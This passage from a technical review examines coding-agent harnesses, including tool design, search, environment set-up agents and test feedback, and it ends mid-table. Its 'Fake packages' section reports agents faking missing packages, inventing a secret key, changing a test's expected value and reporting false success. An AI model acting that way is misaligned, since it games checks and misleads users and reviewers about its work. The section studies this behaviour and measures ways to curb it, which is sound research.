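Finally, the harness has to limit how much output it returns. Fan and colleagues cut every result at 24,000 characters, roughly 6,000 tokens. Codex allowed about 40,000 characters in Yang, Yu and Desell's runs. In one run, a broad keyword search matched unrelated test data and reached that limit, while a narrower search for the same task returned 1,514 characters. Keeping 10,000 tokens of output in the history for twenty calls costs $1.60 on GPT-6.2 Astra without caching and about 18 cents with it.

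Which part the harness cuts also matters. Test programs usually print their summary last, while the first compiler error is often the one that caused the others, so cutting only the middle serves both cases. Output can also be too short. A successful `sed -i` prints nothing, which a model may treat as a failure, so SWE-agent returns a message that the command ran successfully without output.

### Finding the right lines

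An agent usually starts its search with words from the issue. Yang and colleagues found that SWE-agent began either by writing a script to reproduce the bug or by searching whole folders, and then narrowed the search to single files and lines. Searching for the issue's words works well when the code uses them too. If the shop's code calls the discount a `rebate`, a search for "discount" misses it. The agent can try synonyms, or start from something it can find, such as the checkout page, and follow the function calls from there. It can also search the project's Git history. For example, `git log -S BULK_THRESHOLD` lists the commits that added or removed that name. On a benchmark, the history could contain the official fix, so Yang, Yu and Desell reduced it to a single commit before each run.

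A search for a common word such as "total" may return thousands of lines. The model can request only file names, or keep the first 50 lines by adding `| head -50`. A dedicated search tool can also enforce a limit. When there are more than 50 matches, SWE-agent's search returns only a message to narrow the query, while Fan and colleagues' tool returns up to 100 matches.

*BC-Bench* (Sun and Hansen, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on how often agents end up in the wrong part of the code. It contains 101 bugs from Microsoft's Business Central, which companies use for accounting, sales and stock. The code is written in AL, a language few public projects use. Most of the bugs are in one application with more than two million lines, and the median human fix changes nine lines. Claude Opus 4.6, working in GitHub Copilot, tried to fix each bug five times and failed in 176 of 505 attempts.

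| Reason for failure | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Edited none of the files in the human fix | 52 | 29.5% |
| Edited the right file in the wrong region | 32 | 18.2% |
| Edited the right region, but wrongly | 78 | 44.3% |
| Patch did not build | 10 | 5.7% |
| Ran out of time | 4 | 2.3% |

In 47.7% of the failures, the agent edited the wrong file or region. Only 5.7% of the failures involved code that did not build, even though the language was unusual and the agents could not compile or run anything.

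The classification compares each failed patch with the human fix, so it only approximates whether the search failed. An agent may have read the right function, misunderstood it and decided to make the change elsewhere. The 176 failures also come from just 50 bugs, so a few hard ones count up to five times. The agents also could not run the program to watch a bug happen, and Fan and colleagues' figures for Python suggest that this made a difference. Their agents could run code, and a model that judged the failed runs attributed 28% of them to the wrong file or region for the largest model, Nemotron-3 550B, and 65% for the smallest, Nemotron-3 30B.

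Sun and Hansen also examined the 22 bugs behind the 78 failures in the right region. In ten, the fix was incomplete, for example missing an edge case. In ten others, the fix implemented the wrong business rule, and in two it misused the language. Better search would probably help with some of these, such as a fix to `order_total` that overlooks `quote_total`. Sun and Hansen propose testing language servers, programs that parse a project and can list every use of a name, but have not yet measured how much they help.

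### SWE-agent's special interface in 2024

In 2024, when models were much weaker, Yang and colleagues argued that a plain shell suited people better than models. Shell commands can have dozens of options, give no feedback after an edit and may print far too much. They designed a small set of commands for language models, developed it with GPT-4 Turbo and called it an agent-computer interface.

The interface has three main parts: search commands, a file viewer and an edit command. The search commands look for file names, or for text in one file or a whole folder. The file viewer shows up to 100 numbered lines at a time, with the file's total length and the number of lines hidden above and below. The agent can scroll or jump to a line. The edit command replaces a range of lines with new text, and the viewer then shows the new version. A linter checks the result, and if the edit has introduced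 a serious error, the harness discards it and shows the model the error with the code before and after the edit.

On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 easier tasks from SWE-bench, GPT-4 Turbo resolved 18.0% with SWE-agent's interface and 11.0% with only a shell when both prompts included a worked example of a solved task. The interface itself therefore accounted for about seven points. The often-cited gain of 10.7 points compares SWE-agent with a shell agent that had no worked example and resolved 7.3%.

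Yang and colleagues then changed one part at a time:

| Version of SWE-agent | Resolve rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 18.0% | |
| No edit command | 10.3% | −7.7 |
| Edit command without the syntax check | 15.0% | −3.0 |
| No search commands | 15.7% | −2.3 |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% | −6.0 |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% | −3.7 |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% | −5.3 |
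| All earlier output kept in full | 15.0% | −3.0 |
| No demonstration | 16.3% | −1.7 |

A difference of 1.7 points on 300 tasks is five tasks, so the smallest differences could be chance. The edit command mattered most. Without it, SWE-agent did no better than the plain shell agent with a demonstration, even though it still had the search commands and the viewer. The model then had to write out whole files or use `sed`, which is awkward for changes of several lines, and neither method showed it the result.

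Agents did worse with one of the search designs than with none. It showed one match at a time, as a code editor does, with commands for the next and previous match. The agents tended to step through every match until they used up their budget or context window.

Even with the edit command, 51.7% of GPT-4 Turbo's runs on the full benchmark contained at least one failed edit. An agent that started to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but that chance fell to 57.2% after one failed edit. Models of that period often got stuck on the same piece of code, which the syntax check was meant to prevent.

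SWE-agent's developers have since dropped most of these ideas in mini-SWE-agent, which has no viewer, edit command or syntax check and keeps all earlier output. It scores over 74%, but with newer models and on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, so the score doesn't show what the 2024 tools would add today. Measuring that would require running the same current model with both kinds of harness.

### Dedicated tools and bash alone in 2026

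Fan and colleagues made that comparison in September 2026. They ran four open models in one harness and changed only the models' tools. In one version, the models had a shell and separate tools for reading, writing, editing, listing and searching files and for fetching web pages. In the other, they had only the shell. The models were Mistral-Medium-3.5-128B and three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3. Each model attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and all 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.1 once with each set of tools.

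| Model | SWE-bench Verified, tools → bash only | Cost per task | Terminal-Bench 2.1, tools → bash only | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% → 10.2% | $0.09 → $0.03 | 13.5% → 3.4% | $0.14 → $0.02 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% → 42.4% | $0.34 → $0.35 | 28.1% → 23.6% | $0.28 → $0.41 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% → 69.4% | $2.33 → $1.11 | 44.9% → 50.6% | $2.43 → $1.70 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% → 45.4% | $3.14 → $1.72 | 37.1% → 43.8% | $2.22 → $2.75 |

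The largest Nemotron model did at least as well with bash alone as with the dedicated tools, and cost half as much to run on SWE-bench Verified. Its gain on that benchmark was statistically significant, while its gain on Terminal-Bench was five tasks. The smallest model needed the dedicated tools. Its bash-only runs cost little mainly because they ended early. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of them ended after the model called a tool that did not exist in that version, apparently because of its training. Part of its drop in performance therefore reflects trouble adapting to an unfamiliar set of tools rather than trouble writing shell commands.

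Mistral scored highest of the four on SWE-bench Verified with the dedicated tools but lost 23 points without them, so a strong model can't always do without tools. It never edited a source file in 32.8% of its bash-only runs, compared with 1.2% with tools, and it failed to reach the right file far more often. On Terminal-Bench it did slightly better with bash alone. When it had the dedicated tools as well, it still used the shell for 72% of its actions there, compared with 40% on SWE-bench Verified. A developer therefore has to test each model on the kind of work it will do.

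Fan and colleagues attribute the largest model's savings to doing more with each command. With bash alone, it made 67 tool calls per SWE-bench task instead of 98, because one command can search, edit and run a test. Their edit tool probably added to the difference. It rejects any change to a file the model has not read in full, so to fix line 812 of `pricing.py` the model would have to load all 12,000 tokens of the file, whereas with only a shell it could read forty lines and change one.

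The experiment changed more than the list of tools. The dedicated tools check whether a file has changed since the model read it and report syntax errors after an edit to a Python file, but shell commands bypass both checks. The bash-only version's instructions warn the model that nothing validates its edits and tell it to read the file back.

### New files and rewritten files

Without an edit tool, a model might fall back on writing out whole files, and one of Fan and colleagues' measurements seems to show this happening. On Terminal-Bench, the share of file-writing actions that they label "create or replace" rose for every model when only bash was available: from 28% to 64% for the smallest, from 39% to 76% for the middle one, from 51% to 76% for the largest and from 28% to 57% for Mistral.

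The label is misleading because the measure mostly counts new files. GPT-5.5 classified each action, and its instructions define "create" as writing a file at a path that the agent has not written to before in the run. If the agent rewrites one of its own files from beginning to end, that counts as "modify", just as a one-line change does. A model that writes a fresh script for each step, as people often do at the command line, raises the share of new files without regenerating anything. The instructions also classify a Python script typed straight into the shell as running code. If such a script edits a file, the edit may not be counted as a modification, which would raise the share further.

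Their SWE-bench figures are closer to the question. With bash alone, the largest Nemotron model returned 1.5 times per task, instead of 4.6, to a file it had already edited. Its largest edit in a typical run grew from 18 lines to 54, which is still a small part of a file like `pricing.py`. The smallest model's and Mistral's largest edits became shorter. Both versions of the instructions told the models to prefer small edits to rewriting a file, so an agent without that advice might behave differently.

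### Doing everything by running code

In July 2026, Yang, Yu and Desell compared three set-ups for two commercial agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5. The first set-up had the agent's usual tools. The second removed the editing tools but kept the shell and the tools for reading and searching. The third had only `execute_code`, a tool that runs Python or shell code in a persistent session. The agents worked on 100 SWE-bench tasks and on 93 computation tasks the researchers had written, such as processing data or training a small model. Each agent attempted every task three times in each set-up.

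The choice of tools hardly affected whether an agent succeeded. Pass rates with `execute_code` were within three points of the cheapest alternative in every comparison, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The costs differed more:

| Tasks | Agent | Cost with `execute_code` against the cheapest alternative | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Claude Code | −24.6% | Yes |
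| Computation | Codex | −6.7% | No |
| SWE-bench | Claude Code | +14.4% | No |
| SWE-bench | Codex | −19.9% | Yes |

On computation tasks the agent mostly writes new code and runs it, which a single script does in one call. Claude's input fell by a third. On SWE-bench the agent has to change existing files, and with `execute_code` it has to write a small program for each change:

```
p = "pricing.py"
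s = open(p).read()
old = "    if total > BULK_THRESHOLD:"
assert s.count(old) == 1
open(p, "w").write(s.replace(old, "    if total >= BULK_THRESHOLD:"))
```

This is a search/replace edit, including the check that the old text occurs exactly once, but the model has to write the tool as well as the edit. Claude wrote 40% more output tokens on SWE-bench with `execute_code`, and the excess was larger on tasks with more text to edit. The extra tokens account for only part of the higher cost. On the 49 tasks that Claude usually solved in all three set-ups, `execute_code` cost only 4.1% more, so most of the difference came from long runs on tasks that it failed. The overall increase isn't statistically significant, so it may be partly chance.

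Codex saved money on the same tasks because its scripts combined several lookups and limited the longest outputs. It made 17 tool calls per run instead of 23, although the number of requests to the model stayed at about 18. Typical outputs were as long as before, but the scripts selected what to print, so the longest 1% began at about 17,000 characters instead of 40,000. Claude did not combine calls this way on SWE-bench, and made slightly more calls with `execute_code` than with its usual tools.

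The Codex results have a caveat, because Codex has no setting that turns off its patch tool and the researchers could only tell the model in the prompt not to use it. The model mostly complied. In one complete round of the SWE-bench tasks, it used the tool 344 times in the ordinary set-up and at most seven times in each restricted one.

Removing the editing tools did not always save money. On SWE-bench, Codex was most expensive with the shell but without the editing tools, costing 4.8% more than with its usual tools, whereas Fan and colleagues' largest model halved its costs with bash alone. The difference is probably due to the tools each started with. Codex already does most of its work through a shell and a patch tool, while Fan and colleagues' harness spread the same work over many small tools, which their model called 98 times per task.

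## Installing packages and building an environment in which the code runs

In most of the experiments so far, someone had installed the software before the agent began. An agent that starts with an unfamiliar repository on a bare machine has to install the software itself. The shop's tests lacked only `freezegun`, but many repositories need much more, and their instructions often leave out some of what is needed.

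### Why a repository may not run as downloaded

A repository holds a project's own code, but running that code also requires other people's packages, a suitable version of the programming language, and libraries on the machine. Python projects usually list their packages in a file such as `requirements.txt`, but the list can be incomplete. If a developer already has `freezegun` installed, the tests pass even when the list omits it, so the error appears only for someone who doesn't have the package. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) cites one study in which over 90% of published Jupyter notebooks (documents that combine code with its results) did not record their external dependencies, and another in which only 25% of the R files in a research archive ran at the first attempt.

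The name used to import a package can also differ from the name used to install it. For example, `import docx` needs the package `python-docx`, while `docx` is a different package. *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (Pan, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a run in which a set-up agent installed the wrong one, although the project's own dependency list had the right name.

Package versions can also conflict. If the shop's payment package needs version 1 of some library and its shipping package needs version 2, the agent has to find releases of the two packages that work with the same version. The code may also need a particular version of the language. *SETUPX* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tried to install the business application ERPNext with Python 3.11. The code needed Python 3.14, so the installation stopped with a syntax error, although the code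 was correct.

Some packages need software that Python's installer, `pip`, does not provide. If the shop keeps its orders in PostgreSQL, a database program, its code may connect through the package `psycopg2`, which needs a compiler and PostgreSQL's developer files to install. Other languages have the same problem. In an example from *EnvPilot* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), Rust's build tool failed until the agent installed a missing system library with one short command.

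Finally, the project may depend on something outside the machine, such as a running database, a paid online service or a company's private package server. *RAT* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) examined the Python repositories that its agent could not set up. The main errors were failed connections to services and crashes after installation, typically because of missing system libraries or incompatible binaries. An agent can often work out which library is missing, but it has to be given any password that a service requires.

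### From the documentation to a Dockerfile

Agents usually install packages in a container, so that a bad installation doesn't damage the machine. They begin by reading how the project is installed. The configuration file for continuous integration (CI) is often a better guide than the README, whose instructions go out of date because nobody has to run them. CI installs the project on a clean machine and runs its tests after every change, so its configuration file lists commands that worked recently.

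Huang and colleagues give the example of a package that connects web applications to a message broker. Their agent read the CI file and saw that the tests needed a running broker. Repo2Run, an older set-up agent, kept changing Python packages instead and never solved the problem.

The agent then picks a base image, the ready-made system from which the container starts. Huang and colleagues found that an average of 63.2% of a repository's tests passed when their agent chose an image to suit the repository, as it normally does, compared with 40.5% when it always started from a standard image for the language.

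For the shop, the CI file might show Python 3.12, a PostgreSQL database and an extra command that installs `freezegun`, so the agent learns about the undeclared package before any test fails. The agent takes a small Python 3.12 image and starts installing the listed packages. The installation of `psycopg2` fails with an error that `pg_config`, a small program included in PostgreSQL's developer files, cannot be found. The agent installs those files and a compiler with the operating system's package manager, then retries the installation.

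A failed command can still change the machine. If a command upgrades a library and then fails to install the package that needed the upgrade, the upgraded library stays and may break something else. Set-up agents therefore save a snapshot of the container and restore it when a step goes wrong.

When everything works, the agent writes the successful commands into a Dockerfile, a recipe from which the program Docker can build the same container again:

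```
FROM python:3.12-slim
RUN apt-get update && apt-get install -y gcc libpq-dev
WORKDIR /shop
COPY . .
RUN pip install -r requirements.txt freezegun
```

An agent's build recipe may not reproduce the container the agent worked in, because the agent can leave out a command or rely on a file it created along the way. Pan and colleagues rebuilt several agents' environments from scratch for 200 Python repositories. The image failed to build for 22 of Claude Code's Dockerfiles, 33 of Repo2Run's, and only one from Graph2Env, the researchers' own system, which replays its script in a fresh container before accepting the result.

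### Two designs: Repo2Run and SetupX

Before 2025, programs such as `pipreqs` guessed a project's packages from its import statements without running anything. In 2025 several groups published agents that install packages, read any errors and try again. ExecutionAgent was tested on 50 projects in fourteen languages and ran the tests of 33. Repo2Run (Hu et al.) built a working test environment for 86.0% of its Python repositories, while `pipreqs` managed 6.0%.

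In Repo2Run, as Matter describes it, the harness saves a snapshot of the container before any command that may change it. If the command fails, the harness restores the snapshot, and the model reads the error and tries something else. If the model switches to another base image, the set-up starts over. The agent is finished when the test program can load the test files and list the tests in them. The harness then turns the commands it has kept into a Dockerfile and rebuilds the container from it.

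This rollback undoes only the command that failed. Suppose the agent's fifth command upgrades a library for the shop's shipping package, and the ninth fails because the payment package can't use the new version. Repo2Run kept the upgrade because the fifth command succeeded, so restoring the state before the ninth doesn't resolve the conflict.

Zhou and colleagues designed SetupX, published in May 2026, partly for this case. It keeps snapshots in a stack, and the model can return to any earlier one. It also has a database of fixes from earlier set-ups. Each entry holds typical error messages, advice in ordinary language, commands and a record of how often the fix has worked. When a command fails, the harness looks for similar errors and ranks the entries:

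score = similarity × (1 + success rate) × weight

An entry used at least five times has a weight of 1.5 if its success rate is 20% or more and 0.6 if it is below 10%. All other entries have a weight of 1. One entry, about conflicts in the package manager Poetry, succeeded in 37 of 63 uses. With a similarity of 0.8, it scores 0.8 × 1.59 × 1.5 = 1.9, while an untried entry with a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.9. A language model then picks up to three of the ten best entries. The agent adapts a suggestion to the repository, takes a snapshot, tries the suggestion, and restores the snapshot if the errors have not improved.

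SetupX set up 92 of 100 Python repositories with the database and 82 without it. The filtering matters as much as the stored fixes. When Zhou and colleagues added made-up noise to the database and dropped the model's selection step, SetupX set up only 81. Chen and colleagues built a similar memory of 667 past fixes and report a 75% success rate on 112 projects in nine languages.

SetupX also has an unusual final check that uses two models. The first, acting as a prosecutor, loads the main packages, tries commands from the README, runs the tests and lists everything that looks wrong with the set-up. The second, the judge, runs one or two commands to check each listed problem. If the judge confirms even one, the set-up fails. Faults in the project's own code don't count against the agent.

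### Five measures of success

Researchers use the word "success" for at least five different results:

| Measure | What the check does for the shop | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Packages installed | `pip install` ends without an error | The list omits `freezegun` |
| Imports resolved | A program finds a module for each import, without loading any | A module crashes when Python loads it |
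| Tests collected | `pytest --collect-only` loads the test files and lists the tests | The database isn't running |
| Tests run | The tests run, and most pass | The tests skip the checkout page |
| Program works | The shop starts and accepts an order | Rarer features fail |

Different tests of whether an environment is ready can give very different results. EnvBench, a 2025 benchmark with its own set-up tool, counts a Python repository as ready if a static checker finds no missing imports. By that test, 90% of the repositories its tool set up were ready, but only 38% were when the prosecutor in Zhou and colleagues' study loaded the packages in the container. The 38% is also the tool's overall pass rate in that study, where the prosecutor could raise other problems too, so failed imports may not explain the whole gap.

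Pan and colleagues found another gap between collecting tests and passing them. Claude Code's environments collected tests without errors in 71.5% of the repositories, but on average only 50.3% of a repository's tests passed. In Graph2Env's working environments, 55.6% of test failures were database-type errors, mainly because nobody had started a service such as PostgreSQL. These errors don't appear during collection because loading a test file doesn't require the database.

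*HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also checks whether the program itself runs. It reports that, of 122 repositories from Repo2Run's benchmark, 110 reached the testing level and only 55 ran. These levels are lenient, because one successful command is enough to reach each, and printing a program's version number can count as a test. Reaching the testing level on 110 repositories is therefore not evidence that HerAgent beats Repo2Run, which collected the tests of 109.

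A check that the agent's own software writes is the easiest to pass. Huang and colleagues' agent did best, at 92.0%, on repositories without tests, where its software wrote small checks such as loading the main module. It reached 50.5% on repositories that came with both tests and working container files.

### Why the rankings change from study to study

Three of the 2026 studies compare a new system with Claude Code, and the new system wins each time:

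| Study | Measure | Study's own system | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, 100 repositories | Repositories that pass the prosecutor and judge | SetupX 92% | 73% |
| Huang and colleagues, 30 repositories | Average share of tests passed | RAT 76.7% | 33.2% |
| Pan and colleagues, 200 repositories | Repositories whose tests load | Graph2Env 81.0% | 71.5% |
| Pan and colleagues, 200 repositories | Average share of tests passed | Graph2Env 59.3% | 50.3% |

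The earlier winners all finished far behind Claude Code in Pan and colleagues' evaluation. SetupX collected the tests of 52.5% of the repositories, RAT 44.0% and Repo2Run 42.5%.

Most of the drop in SetupX's results seems to come from rebuilding the environment. SetupX doesn't write a Dockerfile, so Pan and colleagues replayed the commands it had saved, which produced a container for 126 repositories, against 171 for Claude Code. Among the containers that did build, tests loaded in 83% of SetupX's and 84% of Claude Code's. Zhou and colleagues had evaluated the original container in which SetupX had worked. Their result is more relevant to a user who needs the environment once, and Pan and colleagues' result to one who will need to build it again. The two studies also used different repositories, because Pan and colleagues favoured ones that an agent could not set up within ten steps.

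In these comparisons, Zhou and colleagues ran every system with qwen3.5-plus and Pan and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the Claude Code figures describe Anthropic's harness with another company's model. Pan and colleagues' preparations provide better evidence on current models. To count each repository's tests, they had Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 set up the repository, with up to three attempts of an hour each. It produced a certified environment for at least 191 of the 200 repositories, in a median of seven minutes and at a median cost of $1.05. This is not a fair success rate, since the researchers may have left out repositories on which it failed. Still, it suggests that a strong model in a general harness can get the tests of most Python projects to load.

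C and C++ projects are harder to set up, because they have no standard package manager and compile against whatever libraries the machine has. Li and colleagues report that, of 24 such projects, HerAgent installed 23, ran tests in 20 and ran the program itself in 17, while ExecutionAgent installed 16 and ran tests in 12. HerAgent keeps the whole set-up in one shell script. After each failure it edits the script and runs it again from the start, so the script keeps every fix. For the media player mpv, the build failed on three missing libraries in turn, and HerAgent added each one to the script. It then had to create a media file for mpv to play.

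### Finishing on the wrong check

*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) has 51 tasks that are harder still. The agent gets a research paper, its code and a new virtual machine without graphics drivers, and has 10 to 60 minutes to get a particular experiment from the paper running. A hidden program then runs a shortened version of the experiment. Some tasks require building an operating-system kernel, and others involve code from 2011. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 51.0% of the tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 47.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was well behind at 27.5%, and the two weakest models, GPT-5.4-Mini and Grok 4.20, solved only 7.8% and 11.8%. All five models are older than those OpenAI and Google now sell.

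In 102 of the 181 failures, the agent ended the run while it still had time and steps left. The two weakest models account for 70 of these. The three stronger models also often stopped too early, but this happened in fewer than half of their failures (32 of 89).

Those 32 runs are more instructive because in all of them the agent had run a serious check and reported success. In one, GPT-5.3-Codex had to set up AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models. It installed the method's own package, tested it on a tiny artificial model and declared the task complete. The paper's experiment uses a real language model, and the agent had not installed the libraries that model needs, so the hidden check failed at an import. Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent should derive its final check from the task, for example by running one step of the real experiment. For the shop, that would mean placing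 an order, not just loading `pricing.py`.

After a failed command, agents in successful runs looked at logs or changed the command 52.9% of the time, compared with 36.3% in failed runs, where they more often waited or repeated themselves. Harder tasks probably produce more repetition whatever the agent does, so the difference doesn't show that reading logs caused the success.

### Fake packages

An agent that cannot obtain a package can fake it to make the tests pass. Suppose the shop calculates loyalty points with a package from a supplier's private server, and the agent has no password. It can write a small module with the same name whose functions return what the tests expect. The tests then pass, but the shop may not work with the real package. If the agent installs the fake outside the repository, the fake won't appear in the patch, just as `freezegun` didn't, so a reviewer won't see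 it.

In a student report at Uppsala University from November 2026, Matter tested how often agents fake a package or alter tests, which Matter calls fabrication. Matter created four small repositories, each of which needs a package that the agent has no legitimate way to get. The package is on a server that requires a password, on a company network, available only from a vendor, or behind a security certificate that the machine does not trust. Any run that ends with passing tests must therefore have involved fabrication.

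In the first trials, nearly every agent fabricated the package in both Repo2Run and SetupX, across four different models. Both harnesses reported success. Each repository had a file explaining where the package came from, but most agents never opened it.

The problem also appeared in real code. Matter removed a publicly available component from each of three existing projects, and SetupX restored it correctly every time. In a fourth project, Matter added a test that depended on a secret key. SetupX's agent searched for the key, tried to guess it, and then invented one. It wrote a package that supplied the invented key and changed the test's expected value to match.

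Matter next added a rule to SetupX's instructions that forbade the agent to replace a missing package and told it to report that set-up was impossible. The model, Qwen3.5-Plus, fabricated the package in all 16 runs without the rule and in 15 of 24 with it. A difference of that size is unlikely to be chance, but in a later experiment with the rule in the prompt, the agent fabricated the package in all 12 runs. Putting the rule in the repository's documentation hardly helped, as the agent still fabricated the package in 21 of 24 runs.

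Some agents quoted the rule and then justified breaking it. One wrote that a fake vendor package was "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround", and created it in the same step.

### Giving the agent a way to stop

To find out what does help, Matter wrote a bare set-up agent with two tools, a shell and a command for finishing with an explanation. Matter ran each combination of measures 16 times per model on two of the impossible repositories, which it had made more realistic because an agent had remarked that one looked like a test. The table shows in how many runs the agent fabricated the package.

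| Measures added | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 |
| Tool for reporting a problem | 16 | 16 |
| General policy against cheating | 16 | 16 |
| General policy and reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
| Policy that also bans replacement packages | 14 | 3 |
| Policy with the ban, and reporting tool | 2 | 0 |
| Direct rule in the instructions | 3 | 0 |
| Direct rule and reporting tool, and a report ends the run | 0 | 0 |

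A reporting tool alone had no effect because neither model used it. The direct rule alone cut Qwen's fabrications to three in 16 runs, but in the other 13 it kept working until it reached the 60-step limit. With both the rule and a tool that ended the run, Qwen reported the problem in 15 of 16 runs. Sixteen runs are too few to show that this combination prevents more fabrication than the rule alone, but it more clearly helps the agent stop and tell the user. A third repository, which the agent could set up, served as a control, and no agent wrongly gave up on it in these tests.

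The same measures worked less well in the existing harnesses. In SetupX, 15 of 16 runs fabricated at first. This fell to 7 when Matter added the rule and a reporting option in the harness's own text format, and to 0 when the model had proper tool calls for all its actions. In Repo2Run, 13 of 16 runs still fabricated even with tool calls. This fell to 0 only after Matter replaced the prompt and stopped reminding the model after every step to get the tests to pass.

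These experiments are small and use invented repositories. The controlled ones used only two models, neither among the strongest of late 2026, and Matter did not read every run's record. But they do show that the way a harness defines success can cause the behaviour. Agents also alter tests to pass them.

Matter's rule against reimplementing missing dependencies would be too strict for some honest work. In *DeployBench*, an old storage system called SILT needed parts of a library that the library's developers had since removed. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a 52-line file that reimplemented them using standard C++ features, and the system ran. The removed features had a known behaviour, and the hidden check could run the real system. Nobody can check a made-up vendor package in that way. A more practical rule might let the agent write such a replacement as long as it says so and lets the user decide.

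### Internet access during set-up

Most of this work requires internet access, because the agent has to download packages, system libraries and base images. It can also look up the errors it meets, which often have a published solution. SetupX could restore the missing parts of three projects only because it could reach public sources.

Installing a package is risky because it can run its author's code on the machine. Attackers publish harmful packages under names that people are likely to mistype, and an agent that guesses a package name from an import, as with `docx`, can install one by mistake. Attackers also publish packages under the same names as companies' private ones, and an agent that can't reach the company's server may install the attacker's version from the public index. If the machine holds passwords or customer data, the code can send them out over the connection used to install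 the package. On a benchmark, an agent with internet access can also look up the published fix.

Huang and colleagues recommend isolated containers that can reach only approved addresses, with fixed package sources or a company's own copies of them. This blocks most ways of sending data out, but a harmful package on an approved public index can still be installed. A lockfile, which records the exact version and checksum of each package, protects against later changes to a package but not against one that was already harmful when someone chose it.

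Another option is to allow internet access only during package installation. When OpenAI launched the cloud version of Codex in May 2025, the user's installation script could use the internet, but the connection closed before the agent started on the task. This works when the project's dependencies are known in advance, but fails if the agent discovers halfway through the task that it needs `freezegun`, unless the harness lets it request access again. Claude Code, at its launch in 2025, instead relied on the user to approve commands such as `pip install`.

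Cutting the network connection after installation is also a useful test of the set-up. Matter ran the final tests in a fresh container without a network, and Pan and colleagues did the same when they counted each repository's tests. If a project's tests download data as they run, they will fail until the agent adds the download to the recorded set-up.

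## Running tests: what the feedback is worth and where it misleads

Once the shop's tests load and run, the agent can use them to check its work, both before and after it edits the code.

### The cycle in the shop

The employee's test for the discount bug might look like this:

```
def test_discount_at_threshold():
    assert order_total(make_order(100)) == 90.00
```

The agent runs the test before editing anything. This first failure matters as much as the later pass, because a test that already passes on the old code can't show that the edit fixed anything. After changing line 812, the agent runs the test again, which takes about a second and prints a few lines. It runs the full test suite only after that, because the suite can take minutes or hours.

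Suppose the full run ends with three failures:

```
FAILED test_invoice.py::test_invoice_100_euros - assert 90.0 == 100.0
FAILED test_shipping.py::test_rates - ConnectionError
FAILED test_season.py::test_winter_sale - assert 80.0 == 100.0
```

The edit caused only the first failure. That test expects a €100 order to cost €100, which the issue makes clear is wrong, so the agent should correct the expected value and mention the change in its report. The shipping test needs a service that the machine can't reach. The winter sale test uses today's date because its author forgot to fix the date with `freezegun`, so it fails for part of every year.

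To tell old failures from new ones, the agent can set its changes aside with `git stash`, run the failing tests on the old code and bring the changes back. In Python, this can cause later runs to use the old code, because Python keeps compiled copies of source files and reuses a copy if the source file's size and modification time still match. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a cleaned version of the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark, describes agents whose stashing left outdated copies that still matched, so the grading program tested the old code. Deleting the compiled copies prevents this.

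Agents may neglect tests like the one for the invoice. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) compared pull requests made with and without agents. Those made with agents added more tests but changed and deleted fewer existing ones. The study suggests that developers may have to ask agents explicitly to update or delete existing tests.

### Who wrote the test

The tests already in the repository reflect what the maintainers cared about in the past, so they can show that a patch breaks something but rarely cover a newly reported bug. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) found that fail-to-pass tests, which fail until the bug is fixed, keep agents from submitting plausible but wrong patches. It also notes that such tests are often missing when a bug report arrives.

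The agent then has to write its own test, and it bases both the patch and the test on its reading of the issue. If it wrongly assumes that the €100 includes shipping costs, it will write a fix and a test on that assumption, and the test will pass. The hidden tests used to score a benchmark don't have this weakness because someone else wrote them, but the agent can't learn from them while it works.

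Agents vary widely in how much they test on their own. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined six models on SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent, whose instructions only recommend testing edge cases. Kimi K2 Thinking created test files in 97.6% of tasks and solved 63.4%, while GPT-5.2 created them in 2.4% and solved 71.8%. The test-file counts exclude tests run as commands typed directly into the shell, which GPT-5.2 could also use.

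Many of these files hardly test anything. In the tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote on average five assertions, which are lines that fail if a condition is false, and 20 lines that print a value. The agent mostly uses such a file to see what the program does.

Chen and colleagues then changed the instructions for four of the models and ran all 500 tasks again:

| Model | New instruction | Tasks solved | Input tokens per task |
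|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a new test file | 359 → 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a new test file | 371 → 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no new test files | 317 → 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no new test files | 300 → 291 | −32.9% |

None of the differences in solved tasks is statistically significant. GPT-5.2's total did not change, but it solved 27 tasks it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved, which gives an idea of how much results vary from run to run.

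The experiment doesn't prove writing tests is useless, and Chen and colleagues don't claim it does. The two models that had to stop writing test files could still run the project's existing tests. They failed 113 tasks they had solved before and solved 91 they had previously failed. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight.

### Taking execution away

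Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, went further and stopped agents from running the project's code at all. They gave three agents the first 100 tasks of SWE-bench Lite and the first 100 of SWE-bench Verified. In the strictest setting, the instructions forbade running tests, and the machine lacked the project's packages.

| Agent and model | Benchmark | Solved without execution | Solved with unlimited execution | Tokens saved without execution |
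|---|---|---|---|---|
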